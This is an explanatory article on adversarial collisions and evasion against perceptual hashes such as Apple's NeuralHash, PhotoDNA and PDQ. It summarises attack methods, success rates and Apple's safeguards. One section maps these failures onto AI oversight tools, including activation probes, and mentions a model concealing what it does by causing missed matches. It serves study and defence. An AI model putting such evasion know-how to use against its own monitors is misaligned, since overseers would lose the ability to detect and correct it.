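# Adversarial collisions in learned fingerprints and what they imply for AI oversight tools

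## What is a learned fingerprint, and how does it declare a match?

A learned fingerprint is a short code or list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, recording or piece of text so that software can recognise other copies of it. Two copies of one photograph should get nearly the same fingerprint, even if one is smaller or has lost its colour, and two different photographs should get clearly different ones. Online platforms have used older, hand-designed fingerprints since the late 2000s to find copyrighted videos, terrorist propaganda and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among their uploads. Apple brought learned fingerprints to public attention in August 2021, when it announced NeuralHash, part of a system for finding known CSAM in photographs being uploaded to iCloud. Researchers soon made NeuralHash match different images and miss altered copies of the same image,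 and Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security. The case matters beyond photo scanning because several tools for overseeing AI systems also make decisions by comparing numbers that a neural network has computed.

*An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) describes matching in two stages. First, the operator computes a fingerprint for every item it wants to recognise and stores the fingerprints as a reference set. Later, when someone uploads a file, the system computes its fingerprint in the same way and compares it with the stored ones. A match triggers an action chosen by the operator, such as a block, a human review or a report to the authorities. The operator needs only the fingerprints to check for matches, not the original pictures. For CSAM, this is a legal necessity. Apple (2021) explained in its security review of the plan that only one non-governmental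 body in the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, may possess such images, so Apple had to rely on child safety organisations to compute the fingerprints.

### Exact codes and tolerant codes

The strictest kind of fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a fixed formula that turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. MD5, an old formula that many systems still use for simple file matching, produces a 128-bit code, usually written as 32 characters. Farid applies it to the phrase "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" and gets a code that begins 7b2cc72c. Changing the first letter to a lower-case "a" gives a code that begins 6df033f2, and no one could tell from the two codes that the phrases are almost the same. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. Because of it, comparing two codes is useful only for checking whether they are identical. Unrelated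 files hardly ever match by mistake, but changing a single pixel in a copy of an image is enough to stop it from matching the original.

A perceptual hash is a short code designed to stay nearly the same when someone alters an image without changing what it shows, so it deliberately lacks the avalanche effect. Farid's first example, which is deliberately crude, averages the red, green and blue values over the whole picture and keeps the three numbers. A photograph of a welder gives (92, 88, 73), a photograph of a sunflower gives (155, 153, 17), and the straight-line distance between them is about 106. Recompressing the welder photograph might change the 92 to 91, a distance of 1. If a system declared a match at any distance below 5, for example, it would match the recompressed copy to the original welder photograph but would not match the sunflower.

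This toy hash can also miss copies and match different pictures, the two failures that matter later. A slight shift of hue changes the averages, so an altered copy no longer matches. Only about 16.8 million codes exist, so any larger collection of different pictures must contain some that share a code. Better formulas cut the image into blocks and measure edges instead of colours. This helps a great deal, but Farid finds the same tension between distinctiveness and resilience in all of them, because a hash that tolerates more alteration will also match different pictures more often.

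### How NeuralHash turns a picture into 96 bits

NeuralHash replaces most of the hand-made formula with a trained network. The software first resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels and rescales the pixel values to a standard range. It then feeds the result into a convolutional network, which uses small filters to look for local patterns. The network has a compact design called MobileNetV3, with about 1.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). That is tiny by the standards of current AI models and small enough to run on a phone. The network outputs an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that represents the picture, and is trained to give similar pictures similar embeddings.

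Apple used contrastive training, in which the network learns from pairs of images, so no engineer decides what the 128 numbers measure. One pair contains a photograph and an altered copy of it, and another contains the same photograph and a different picture, called a distractor. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the embeddings of the photograph and its copy move closer together, while those of the photograph and the distractor move apart. Over many rounds, the network learns to ignore the kinds of changes made in the altered copies and to respond to whatever distinguishes one picture from another. The procedure does not involve CSAM. Apple stressed that NeuralHash does not classify what a picture shows and only determines whether two images are really the same one.

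Contrastive training rewards correct distances only for the pictures and alterations that the trainers supplied. It does not guarantee correct distances for other inputs, and an adversary can search among those.

The last step turns the embedding into bits. Imagine the embedding as a point in a space with 128 dimensions. A flat plane through the centre of that space divides it in half, and the point lies on one side or the other. NeuralHash has 96 such planes, which Apple fixed in advance and stored as a table of numbers. For each plane, the software multiplies the 128 numbers of the embedding by the 128 numbers that describe the plane and adds up the products:

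bit = 1 if w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₂₈e₁₂₈ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

where e is the embedding and w describes the plane. Ninety-six planes give 96 bits, and those bits are the fingerprint.

### A worked example on paper

The same procedure can be done by hand if each embedding has only two numbers, x and y, and there are three planes, which are lines in two dimensions. The three bits indicate whether x is positive, whether y is positive, and whether x is larger than y. The embeddings in the table are invented.

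| Picture | Embedding | Code | Hamming distance from the original | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | (0.8, 0.6) | 111 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Resized copy | (0.75, 0.65) | 111 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Heavily edited copy | (0.6, 0.8) | 110 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Different photograph | (1.0, 0.1) | 111 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated drawing | (−0.6, 0.8) | 010 | 2 | 0.00 |

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions where they differ. The codes 111 and 110 differ only in the last position, so their distance is 1, or one third as a fraction of the bits.

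The heavily edited copy lies close to the original, but the line x = y runs between them, so their codes differ by one bit. The different photograph lies farther from the original, but no line separates them, so their codes are identical. A system that requires equal codes would therefore miss a real copy and accept a wrong picture. If the system allows one differing bit, the edited copy matches the original, but that copy also matches the drawing, because 110 and 010 differ by one bit too. These errors are much rarer with 96 planes than with three, but they can still happen because each bit records only which side of a plane the embedding fell on, not how close it was to the plane.

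If the planes lie at random angles, the chance that any one of them separates two embeddings equals the angle between the embeddings divided by 180 degrees. Two embeddings at right angles should then differ in about half their bits, and two close copies in only a few. Measurements fit this well. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports that the NeuralHash codes of unrelated pictures differed in 49.7% of their bits on average, or about 48 of the 96, while those of a picture and a small thumbnail of it differed in 8.1%, or nearly eight. That gap leaves plenty of room for a dividing line between copies and unrelated pictures. But only about 1% of the thumbnails kept exactly the code of their original, far short of the ideal that all copies of a picture share one code.

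### Hand-designed hashes and direct comparison of embeddings

The two best-known alternatives to NeuralHash contain no neural network. One is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Farid developed in 2009 and which remains a standard tool for finding CSAM. It produces 1,152 bits by conventional image processing. Microsoft never published the formula, but *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. In that function, the red, green and blue values of a pixel affect the code only through their sum.

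PhotoDNA also differs in how software compares its codes. The software treats them as lists of whole numbers and measures either the sum of the absolute differences (the L1 distance) or the straight-line distance (L2). Microsoft has not disclosed which distance it uses or the threshold for a match. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel therefore tested L2 thresholds of 150 and 175, the ends of a range that earlier research had recommended.

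PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2019, reduces a picture to a small map of brightness, describes that map as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns (a discrete cosine transform), and keeps a grid of 16 by 16 values. Values above the median become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a 256-bit code. Two random codes should differ in 128 bits on average, and PDQ's designers recommend treating a Hamming distance of 30 or less as a confident match. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. When they converted the files to another format, 99.96% of the copies stayed within 30 bits of the original. A far more intrusive alteration put just over half of the copies beyond that limit.

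So the length of a code is weak evidence of whether a machine learned it. The hand-designed hashes use formulas that a person can inspect, but this has not protected them from attack.

Other systems learn an embedding, as NeuralHash does, and stop before the bits. They usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

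Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. (A high cosine similarity means a close match, whereas a low Hamming distance does.) In the worked example, the original and the heavily edited copy both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The different photograph scores 0.86. A system that declares a match above 0.9 would get both right, whereas the three-bit codes got both wrong. Embeddings take up more space, however. At four bytes a number, a 128-number embedding takes up 512 bytes, while a 96-bit code takes up 12.

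Which images a network treats as close depends on how it was trained. SSCD, a copy detector trained on heavily altered copies, learns to identify a particular picture. CLIP, trained on images and their captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone, are general-purpose models whose embeddings reflect what a picture shows. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) points out that such embeddings risk matching two different photographs of the same object. That is a mistake for someone looking for the source of a news photograph, but it may be what someone wants when removing a whole category of image from a dataset.

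### Thresholds and the two errors

Someone has to choose the match threshold, the distance or similarity at which the system declares a match. Loosening it reduces missed matches, where the system fails to match copies of an item, but increases false matches, where it matches different items. Much of the literature calls these errors "false negatives" and "false positives", respectively.

Reasonable choices of threshold can differ widely. PDQ's designers recommend declaring a match when two fingerprints differ in at most 30 of their 256 bits, while *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) allows about 83 and accepts a false-match rate of 1%. That rate may be acceptable in an experiment, but Farid considers even one error in 10,000 untenable on a platform with billions of daily uploads, since it would mean 100,000 false matches for every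 billion files. The size of the reference set also matters, because each stored fingerprint is another chance for a false match. Kazempourradi and colleagues put the tolerable rate for a service with millions of stored items at one in ten million per comparison, or lower.

It is unclear what threshold Apple intended. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing* describes a design that looked only for identical codes, in effect a threshold of zero, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) favours the strict reading. It shows a colour photograph and a black-and-white copy with the same NeuralHash, and describes producing identical codes for similar images as the main purpose of the design. On that reading, the system would have failed to match about 99% of the thumbnails in the measurement above. Apple also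 used the phrase "match threshold" for a different quantity, the number of matching photographs (30 at first) that an account had to contain before Apple could examine any of them.

### Collisions, evasion and access

A collision occurs when two different items have matching fingerprints. For a cryptographic hash, two files are different if they differ by even one bit. A perceptual hash is supposed to match copies of the same photograph, so a match counts as a collision only if the pictures look different to a person, and someone has to judge whether they do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sorted their matching pairs by eye and did not count unclear cases as collisions.

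An accidental collision, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call a natural collision, occurs between two items that nobody has altered. In a targeted collision, someone alters an item so that it matches a chosen fingerprint, deliberately producing a false match. In evasion, someone alters an item so that it no longer matches its own stored fingerprint, producing a missed match. Evasion looks easier in principle because the item's fingerprint can move away from the stored one in any direction, whereas a targeted collision has to match one particular fingerprint.

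How hard either task is depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each pixel affects the embedding. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. An attacker's access to a system can change over time. PDQ's code has been public since 2019. Apple did not publish NeuralHash but shipped it inside its operating systems, and researchers extracted the network and the table of planes from Macs and iPhones. PhotoDNA was a black box for years, and outsiders could run it only with leaked software, until Deryck and colleagues supplied a formula in March 2026.

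To match a stored fingerprint, an attacker has to know at least one fingerprint in the reference set or have a picture that produces one. Apple encrypted its reference set, and its design also prevented a phone from determining whether any of its photographs had matched.

### The same comparison in AI oversight

An oversight tool is a system that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, or internal representations. Four such tools rely on comparisons like those above.

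Provenance lookup recovers the history of a picture, video or recording, including whether an AI model made it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, maintains a standard for signed records of a file's origin and edits. A cryptographic hash ties each record to its file, but this link breaks when a social media site resizes the picture or strips out the record. The standard also allows a soft binding, which is a watermark or fingerprint used to find the record in a repository for a copy that has lost it. Because fingerprints match only approximately, C2PA recommends that a person review any record found by a fingerprint search.

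Dataset filters remove unwanted items from training data before a model learns from them. The filter computes an embedding of each candidate item and discards the item if its embedding is too close to that of a known bad example, a description of unwanted content, or an item already in the collection. Memorization checks compare a trained model's outputs with its training data to find out whether it has reproduced a training item.

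Concept detectors examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it runs. A probe is a small classifier that checks these numbers for signs of a concept such as deception or a dangerous subject. The simplest probe does the same calculation as one of NeuralHash's 96 planes. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and checks which side of the plane the total falls on. Apple fixed its planes in advance, whereas training positions a probe's plane to separate examples with the concept from examples without it. The probe stores no fingerprints, and its reference set is reflected only in the position of the plane. A false match means that the probe reports a concept that is absent, and a missed match means that it fails to report one that is present.

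| Tool | What it compares | Reference set | Who gains from a false match | Who gains from a missed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance lookup | Fingerprint of a file that has lost its record | Fingerprints in a repository of provenance records | Someone who wants a fake to carry another person's credentials | Someone who passes off old or AI-generated material as something else |
| Dataset filter | Embedding of a candidate training item | Embeddings of known bad examples, of descriptions, or of items already collected | Someone who wants legitimate material kept out of a model | Someone who wants harmful or planted items to reach the model |
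| Memorization check | Embedding or code of a model's output | Embeddings or codes of the training items | Someone who wants to accuse a developer of copying | A developer who wants copying to stay hidden, or a user who is extracting protected material |
| Concept detector | Activations inside a model | Labelled examples, condensed into the probe's dividing plane | Someone who wants to bury reviewers in false alarms or get harmless requests blocked | A user whose harmful request should have raised an alarm, or a model that is concealing what it does |

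## How was Apple's NeuralHash made to fail?

Apple announced its photo-scanning plan in early August 2021, and by 18 August outsiders had produced two different pictures with the same NeuralHash. They could work so quickly because Apple planned to compute the fingerprints on each customer's device, so that the company would learn nothing about photographs that did not match. As the security blog Educated Guesswork pointed out, anyone who owns the device can get at the algorithm. Services such as Gmail and Facebook can keep their algorithms secret because they compute fingerprints on their own servers.

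Apple presented the exposure as an advantage because outside researchers could inspect the code and check that it compared photographs only with the encrypted reference set. But anyone who can inspect a neural network can also calculate how to fool it.

### The first collision

Apple had not yet switched the system on, but the model was already in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system that customers were using. On 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a way to run the model on an ordinary computer. The security expert Schneier (2021) reported the discovery the same day in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, and complained that Apple had considered the cryptography but not how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

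The first collision followed within hours. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits it to Cory Cornelius, who used Ygvar's work to construct two different images with the same code. Better examples soon appeared. Tsai's *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) mentions a website where several pictures of kittens all had the same code as one photograph of a dog.

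Ygvar's work also showed that the same picture could get slightly different codes on different devices, even without an attacker. The developer Hector Martin, whom Tsai quotes, reported a difference of nine bits between an iPad and a Mac. Ygvar attributed the differences to rounding errors, which vary by device and accumulate over the network's more than 200 layers. A system that required identical codes could therefore miss a picture because it was processed on a different device. To prevent this, Apple would have had to make the arithmetic consistent across devices or store every variant of each code.

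Apple first responded that people had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash and that the final system would use a different one, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected collisions in the final version too, unless Apple changed the function before launch. Nobody could test this directly because Apple never launched the system. However, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and found collisions even between unaltered pictures. Apple reproduced all their results.

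### Testing the attack on 10,000 pictures

A few example pairs prove that collisions exist, but not that an attacker could force one for a typical picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They extracted the network and the table of planes from a Mac and rebuilt the model in standard research software. To check the copy, they computed codes for 100,000 images, compared them with those from a separately extracted version, and found a difference of one bit in one code.

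The main attacks used the model's gradients, which show how a tiny change to each pixel would change the model's output. The attack changes the picture slightly in a useful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, while trying to keep the picture looking like the original. Training a network works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the network's parameters instead of the picture.

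For the collision test, the researchers used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs as a harmless substitute for Apple's reference set. They took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and tried to give each one the code of a dog photograph. They succeeded with 90.81% of the pictures.

Structural similarity gives an estimate of how visible the alterations were. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The average for the successful collisions was about 0.96. Most of the altered pictures contained patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. In one example, a photograph of a protest march looked almost unchanged but had the same code as a completely different picture.

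The evasion tests used the same 10,000 pictures. This time the aim was only to move each picture's code away from its original value.

| Test | What counted as success | Share of pictures | Mean structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Same code as the nearest dog photograph | 90.81% | 0.96 |
| Evasion, any pixel may change | At least one bit changed | 100% | 0.9999 |
| Evasion, only edges in the picture may change | At least one bit changed | 99.95% | 0.9996 |
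| Evasion, as few pixels as possible | At least one bit changed | 98.21% | 0.9989 |
| Evasion with a large change of code | More than half the bits changed | 100% | 0.96 |

Evasion took far less effort than collision, as expected, since evasion only requires the code to change in some way. In the basic evasion test, the first bit flipped after about five rounds of adjustment on average, while a collision took about 1,190. The pixel changes were about 29 times larger for collisions, measured as straight-line distance. In the evasion test that altered as few pixels as possible, changing an average of 21.5 of the resized picture's 129,600 pixels was enough.

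### What the success rates mean

For each picture, Struppek and colleagues targeted the dog photograph whose code was already closest, which made the attack easier. The 90.81% figure therefore does not mean that an attacker can give nine pictures in ten any code they like. If the bits of unrelated codes behaved like independent coin tosses, the closest of 20,580 codes would typically differ from the picture's own code in 28 or 29 bits, compared with 48 for a code picked at random. In practice, the closest code probably differed in even fewer bits, because NeuralHash's bits are not fully independent.

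An attacker who wants to cause a false match can pick the most convenient stored code, as the researchers did, if they know thousands of codes, but not if they know only one. The kitten pictures show that forcing a single chosen code is possible, but whoever made them could select pictures that worked, so they don't show how often this succeeds. Struppek and colleagues also used image generators to create pictures with a code chosen in advance, but these had visible flaws and were easy to recognise as fakes.

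In other respects the figure may be too low. The researchers gave up on a picture after a fixed number of rounds, and they expected better tuning and a careful choice of pictures to improve the success rate and the appearance of the results. They attacked only NeuralHash, without Apple's real reference set or the checks that would have followed a match.

The 100% success rate for basic evasion is less impressive than it looks, because changing a single bit of the code counted as success. That would defeat a system that required identical codes, but so would shrinking the picture to a thumbnail, almost every time. A system that allowed a few differing bits would still match a copy whose code had changed by one bit.

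The test with larger changes is much stronger evidence. The researchers raised the required change in steps of 5% of the bits, up to half of them, and succeeded with every picture at every step. At the last step, each altered copy differed from its original in more than half its bits, about as much as two unrelated pictures do. No match threshold can fix that, because one loose enough to catch such a copy would also match about half of all unrelated pictures. The copies still looked much like their originals, with an average structural similarity of 0.96.

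An evader may not need access to the model. The researchers applied common edits to nearly 1.3 million pictures. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of the hash bits, but some edits that anyone can make in a photo editor, and later undo, changed more than a third. The researchers suspected that Apple's training had covered some kinds of edits better than others.

In their last experiment, on privacy, the researchers trained a classifier to guess the subject of a picture from its 96-bit code alone. It chose the right one of 1,000 classes 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With 85 broader categories, it was right 8.76% of the time, compared with about 1.2% for random guessing. These guesses are too poor to reveal much about one photograph, but someone holding many codes from the same person could learn something about the collection. The result also shows that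 the codes partly reflect subject matter, although Apple wanted them only to identify particular pictures.

### Apple's protection against false accusations

Apple's main defence was that a false match alone would not get anyone reported. An account would need at least 30 matching photographs, the pictures would have to match again under a second, secret fingerprint, and a person would have to confirm that they showed child sexual abuse. Apple described these safeguards in a document released on 13 August, five days before the first collision (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021). Schneier doubted that the second fingerprint had been part of the original design, because Apple's first specification did not mention it, but Apple had described it before the collision.

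Apple set the minimum of 30 matches to guard against accidental matches. It compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the real reference set and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. Apple cautiously assumed an error rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and chose a minimum that kept the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photographs would contain one false match on average and would almost never contain 30 by chance.

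This reasoning assumes that the errors are largely independent. The privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, whom Tsai quotes, gave an innocent case in which they are not. In a burst of photographs of one subject, an unlucky match for one could mean a match for several. Deliberate collisions violate the assumption altogether, because someone who can make one colliding picture can make 30. The figure of one in a trillion therefore offers no assurance against an attack, and the minimum number of matches only makes the attacker do more work.

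Apple added the second fingerprint to deal with attackers. Once an account reached the minimum number of matches, Apple's servers would be able to open a low-resolution copy of each matching picture, compute its second fingerprint and check that against known CSAM. The second function was secret, so an attacker could not calculate its gradients directly, and a picture optimized to fool NeuralHash would not necessarily fool the second function too. How well this works depends on how different the two functions are. Educated Guesswork speculated that Apple's second function might have a structure like NeuralHash's but use different features, and suggested that Apple publish how often the two make the same mistakes. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how many forged matches the second check would have stopped.

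Struppek and colleagues agreed that a hidden second fingerprint could make collisions less effective, but objected that Apple would then need to be able to see its customers' pictures. Apple's design partly addresses this objection, because its servers could open only the low-resolution copies of matching photographs, and only after the account had reached the minimum number of matches.

Human review is the strongest protection against a false accusation. A reviewer who saw 30 pictures of kittens would not report the account's owner, even if every fingerprint matched one in the reference set. Apple's reviewers could not compare a picture with the original in the reference set, because Apple was not allowed to hold those originals. They would decide only whether a low-resolution copy of the user's picture showed child sexual abuse, so the outcome would depend on the picture's content and the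 reviewer's care rather than on the fingerprint.

Martin also described how the police could send someone more than 30 colliding pictures, which would give Apple access to the person's data, and then demand that data from Apple. As Apple described the design, though, its servers could open only the copies of matching pictures, so the police would mostly get back what they had sent.

The risk of political surveillance is harder to dismiss. Struppek and colleagues imagined a government that adds codes for political pictures to the reference set, or alters such pictures so that they match codes already in it, and then looks for the people who have saved them. Apple's rule of accepting only codes submitted by at least two child safety organisations under different governments addresses the first method. The second would bypass that rule because it leaves the reference set unchanged. Apple said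 that its reviewers would reject the altered pictures and that it would refuse any demand to report them. That protection depends on how the company and its staff behave under pressure, which no test of NeuralHash can measure.

Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk (2026), in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, found a gap in the privacy that the minimum of 30 matches was supposed to provide. They modelled the whole proposal, including how iCloud stores files. To save space, Apple encrypts identical files in a way that lets it recognise them as identical and store only one copy. If one customer's account reaches the minimum and Apple opens a matching photograph, Apple can then find every other customer who has stored exactly the same file, even those whose accounts contain only one match. This is possible even if the fingerprint works perfectly, so an analysis of the matching step alone would miss it.

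### Evasion and overloaded reviewers

All of these safeguards act after a match, so they can reject a false match but cannot catch a known image that was never matched. If someone altered a known image so that its code changed, the image would not reach the second fingerprint or the human reviewer. The minimum of 30 matches makes the problem slightly worse, because an evader only has to alter enough pictures to keep the account below the minimum.

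The blog Educated Guesswork identified no clear countermeasure to evasion in Apple's design. Keeping NeuralHash secret would have made it harder to check whether an alteration had worked, but it would also have prevented outsiders from verifying what the software did. The blog nevertheless argued that the collision changed little, since there were easier ways to avoid detection. Apple's software would not compute fingerprints on a device with iCloud Photos switched off. Canetti and colleagues add that a device running modified software could submit a false fingerprint with a photograph.

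This is a fair reply for people willing to keep their pictures off iCloud or tamper with their devices. The system could still have caught those who took no precautions. But gradient-based evasion would have let someone keep using iCloud normally, on an unmodified phone, with pictures that looked almost the same as the originals. Apple's measured rate of false matches does not measure how often that would have happened.

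Attackers could also have tried to overwhelm the reviewers. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Vice that colliding pictures could do no more than annoy Apple's staff until the company built a filter to remove them. The second fingerprint was meant to be such a filter. If many forgeries passed it, reviewers would have to check each one, and Educated Guesswork warned that human review would cope badly with a very large number. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, they would see copies of innocent people's private pictures, and real cases would have to wait.

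### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple postponed the launch on 3 September 2021, just over two weeks after the first collision, saying it would take more time to "collect input and make improvements" (quoted by the campaign group Heat Initiative, 2026). It abandoned the plan in December 2022. In a statement that appears in Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photo*, Apple cited consultations with experts and promised more investment in Communication Safety, a separate feature that warns children about sexually explicit images.

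Apple gave fuller reasons in a 2023 letter to a child safety group. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning could give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to bulk surveillance. Neither reason refers specifically to collisions. The attacks added to the criticism, but nothing in Apple's explanations suggests that they were the deciding factor.

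The decision also had a drawback. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for Apple to detect child sexual abuse material, writes that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received over a million reports in 2025 from each of Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok, but fewer than 300 from Apple. These figures show how little Apple now detects compared with other large companies, though not how many reports NeuralHash would have produced. Several lawsuits have accused Apple of allowing abuse images to remain on iCloud. A judge dismissed one in July 2026, saying that protecting children was a task for lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

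Apple abandoned the plan, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what NeuralHash now does.

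## Do the attacks work without access to the fingerprinting model?

The main attacks on NeuralHash used gradients calculated from the network. An attacker with black-box access has to estimate them by submitting many slightly different versions of a picture and measuring how much each one changes the fingerprint. Averaging the results shows roughly which changes to make in each round. This takes far more computing than a white-box attack, but it also works on hand-designed hashes such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, which have no usable gradients. Researchers disagree about how often it succeeds under realistic limits.

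### Attacks with a generous number of queries

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested evasion on PDQ and four simpler hand-designed hashes. They assumed a messaging app that scans pictures on the sender's phone before encrypting them, and a sender who can get fingerprints for as many test pictures as they like. For each hash, they made 10,000 attempts to alter an ImageNet picture until it no longer matched the original's stored fingerprint. Every attempt succeeded on four of the hashes, and at least 99.9% succeeded on the fifth.

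The attack started with a tiny permitted change and enlarged it whenever progress stalled, so a near-perfect success rate was likely. The size of the change is therefore more informative than the success rate. Jain and colleagues measured it as the typical change per pixel (the root mean square), on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the full range from black to white. At the loosest match thresholds they tried, the attack succeeded with a change of 0.1 or less on 73% of pictures for PDQ and on 84% to 100% for the other hashes.

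Loosening the threshold further would not have helped. The test used PDQ thresholds of 70, 85 and 90 bits, already far looser than the 30 that PDQ's designers recommend. Jain and colleagues estimated that on WhatsApp, which carried 4.5 billion pictures a day in 2017, a system with 100,000 stored fingerprints would flag about a million innocent pictures a day at 70 bits and 1.6 billion at 90.

They also considered adding altered copies to the reference set, but this would not reliably catch new ones. When they attacked the same picture 50 times, the resulting fingerprints were about as far apart as the match threshold. Requiring several matches before flagging an account did not clearly help. In a simple model, people who shared 100 altered illegal pictures among 1,000 were about as likely to reach the required number of matches as people who shared none.

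The same team then attacked a learned fingerprint in *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks* (Wong, Jain and colleagues, 2022). Their target was the model that had won a 2021 Facebook competition for detecting edited copies. They tested its embeddings directly and also converted them to 256-bit codes, much as NeuralHash does. The attack worked on all 100 pictures against both versions. At a threshold that produced 1% false matches, a change of less than 0.1 was enough for 71% of the pictures to evade the embeddings and 73% to evade the codes, so keeping the full embedding gave no real protection.

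Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, attempted the harder task of targeted collisions, using PDQ's public code and a leaked copy of PhotoDNA. They chose 30 random pairs of pictures and tried to alter the first in each pair until it matched the second. They set the match thresholds at 90 bits for PDQ and an L1 distance of 1,800 for PhotoDNA, just below the smallest distances they found when comparing 157 different photographs with one another.

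All 30 attempts succeeded against PDQ. Against PhotoDNA, 17 to 27 of the 30 reportedly succeeded, depending on the version of the attack. The runs took a few hours on ordinary computers. With more time, the researchers could make the PDQ codes identical, but the pictures became very noisy.

Prokos and colleagues also tested evasion on PhotoDNA, with an attacker who did not see the fingerprint and learned only whether two pictures matched. The attacker could still produce a convincing altered copy in under an hour, but the researchers did not report a success rate.

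### Why a later study found strong resistance

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, argue that the earlier results depended on giving attackers unrealistic freedom. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and an updated version of NeuralHash on 100 pictures, limiting the attacker to about 5,000 queries per picture and a change of at most 0.1. No targeted collision succeeded. The best evasion rates were 92% against PhotoDNA, 28% against NeuralHash and 1% against PDQ.

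| | Jain and colleagues | Prokos and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000 attempts per hash | 30 pairs of pictures for collisions | 100 pictures |
| Queries per picture | Up to 8 million | 30,000 for evasion, 600,000 to 2 million for collisions | About 5,000 |
| Permitted change per pixel | Raised until the attack worked | No fixed limit | 0.1 |
| Match threshold | PDQ: 27% to 35% of bits | PDQ: 35% of bits; PhotoDNA: L1 distance of 1,800 | 10% of bits for collisions, 30% for evasion |
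| Evasion | At least 99.9% | PhotoDNA: 90% | PhotoDNA: 92%; NeuralHash: 28%; PDQ: 1% |
| Targeted collision | Not tested | PhotoDNA: up to 90%; PDQ: 100% | 0% for all three |

The query counts and the 90% evasion rate in the middle column come from Madden and colleagues, who compiled them for comparison.

The limits on queries and on changes to the picture matter more to the disagreement about collisions than the stricter threshold does. Madden and colleagues also counted attempts that came within 40% of the target's bits, a looser standard than Prokos and colleagues used, and still found no successes against PDQ, so the threshold does not explain the disagreement. NeuralHash had some successes at that level, but only because the codes of many unrelated pictures are already that close. According to Madden and colleagues, the successful PDQ collisions had used about 120 times as many queries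 and had changed the pictures by 0.42 per pixel, so they would have failed the 0.1 limit.

An attacker who wants a stranger to save and forward a picture needs it to look normal, but a noisy picture would be enough if the aim is only to trigger an automatic match. The samples are also small, so zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

For evasion, the two studies differ most on PDQ, with a success rate of at least 99.9% for Jain and colleagues and 1% in the other study. The limit on visible change explains roughly a quarter of this gap, since applying it to Jain and colleagues' results lowers their rate to 73% at their loosest threshold. Most of the rest probably comes from the number of queries. Jain and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand for a typical picture, and an attacker with only 5,000 has a much poorer estimate of which changes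 help. The two teams also used different search methods, so it is uncertain how much each factor contributed.

The results also depend on the threshold. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion as successful only if more than 30% of the bits changed, because most pairs of different pictures differ by at least that much. The next table gives their best result for each hash at several thresholds.

| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
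|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| More than 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
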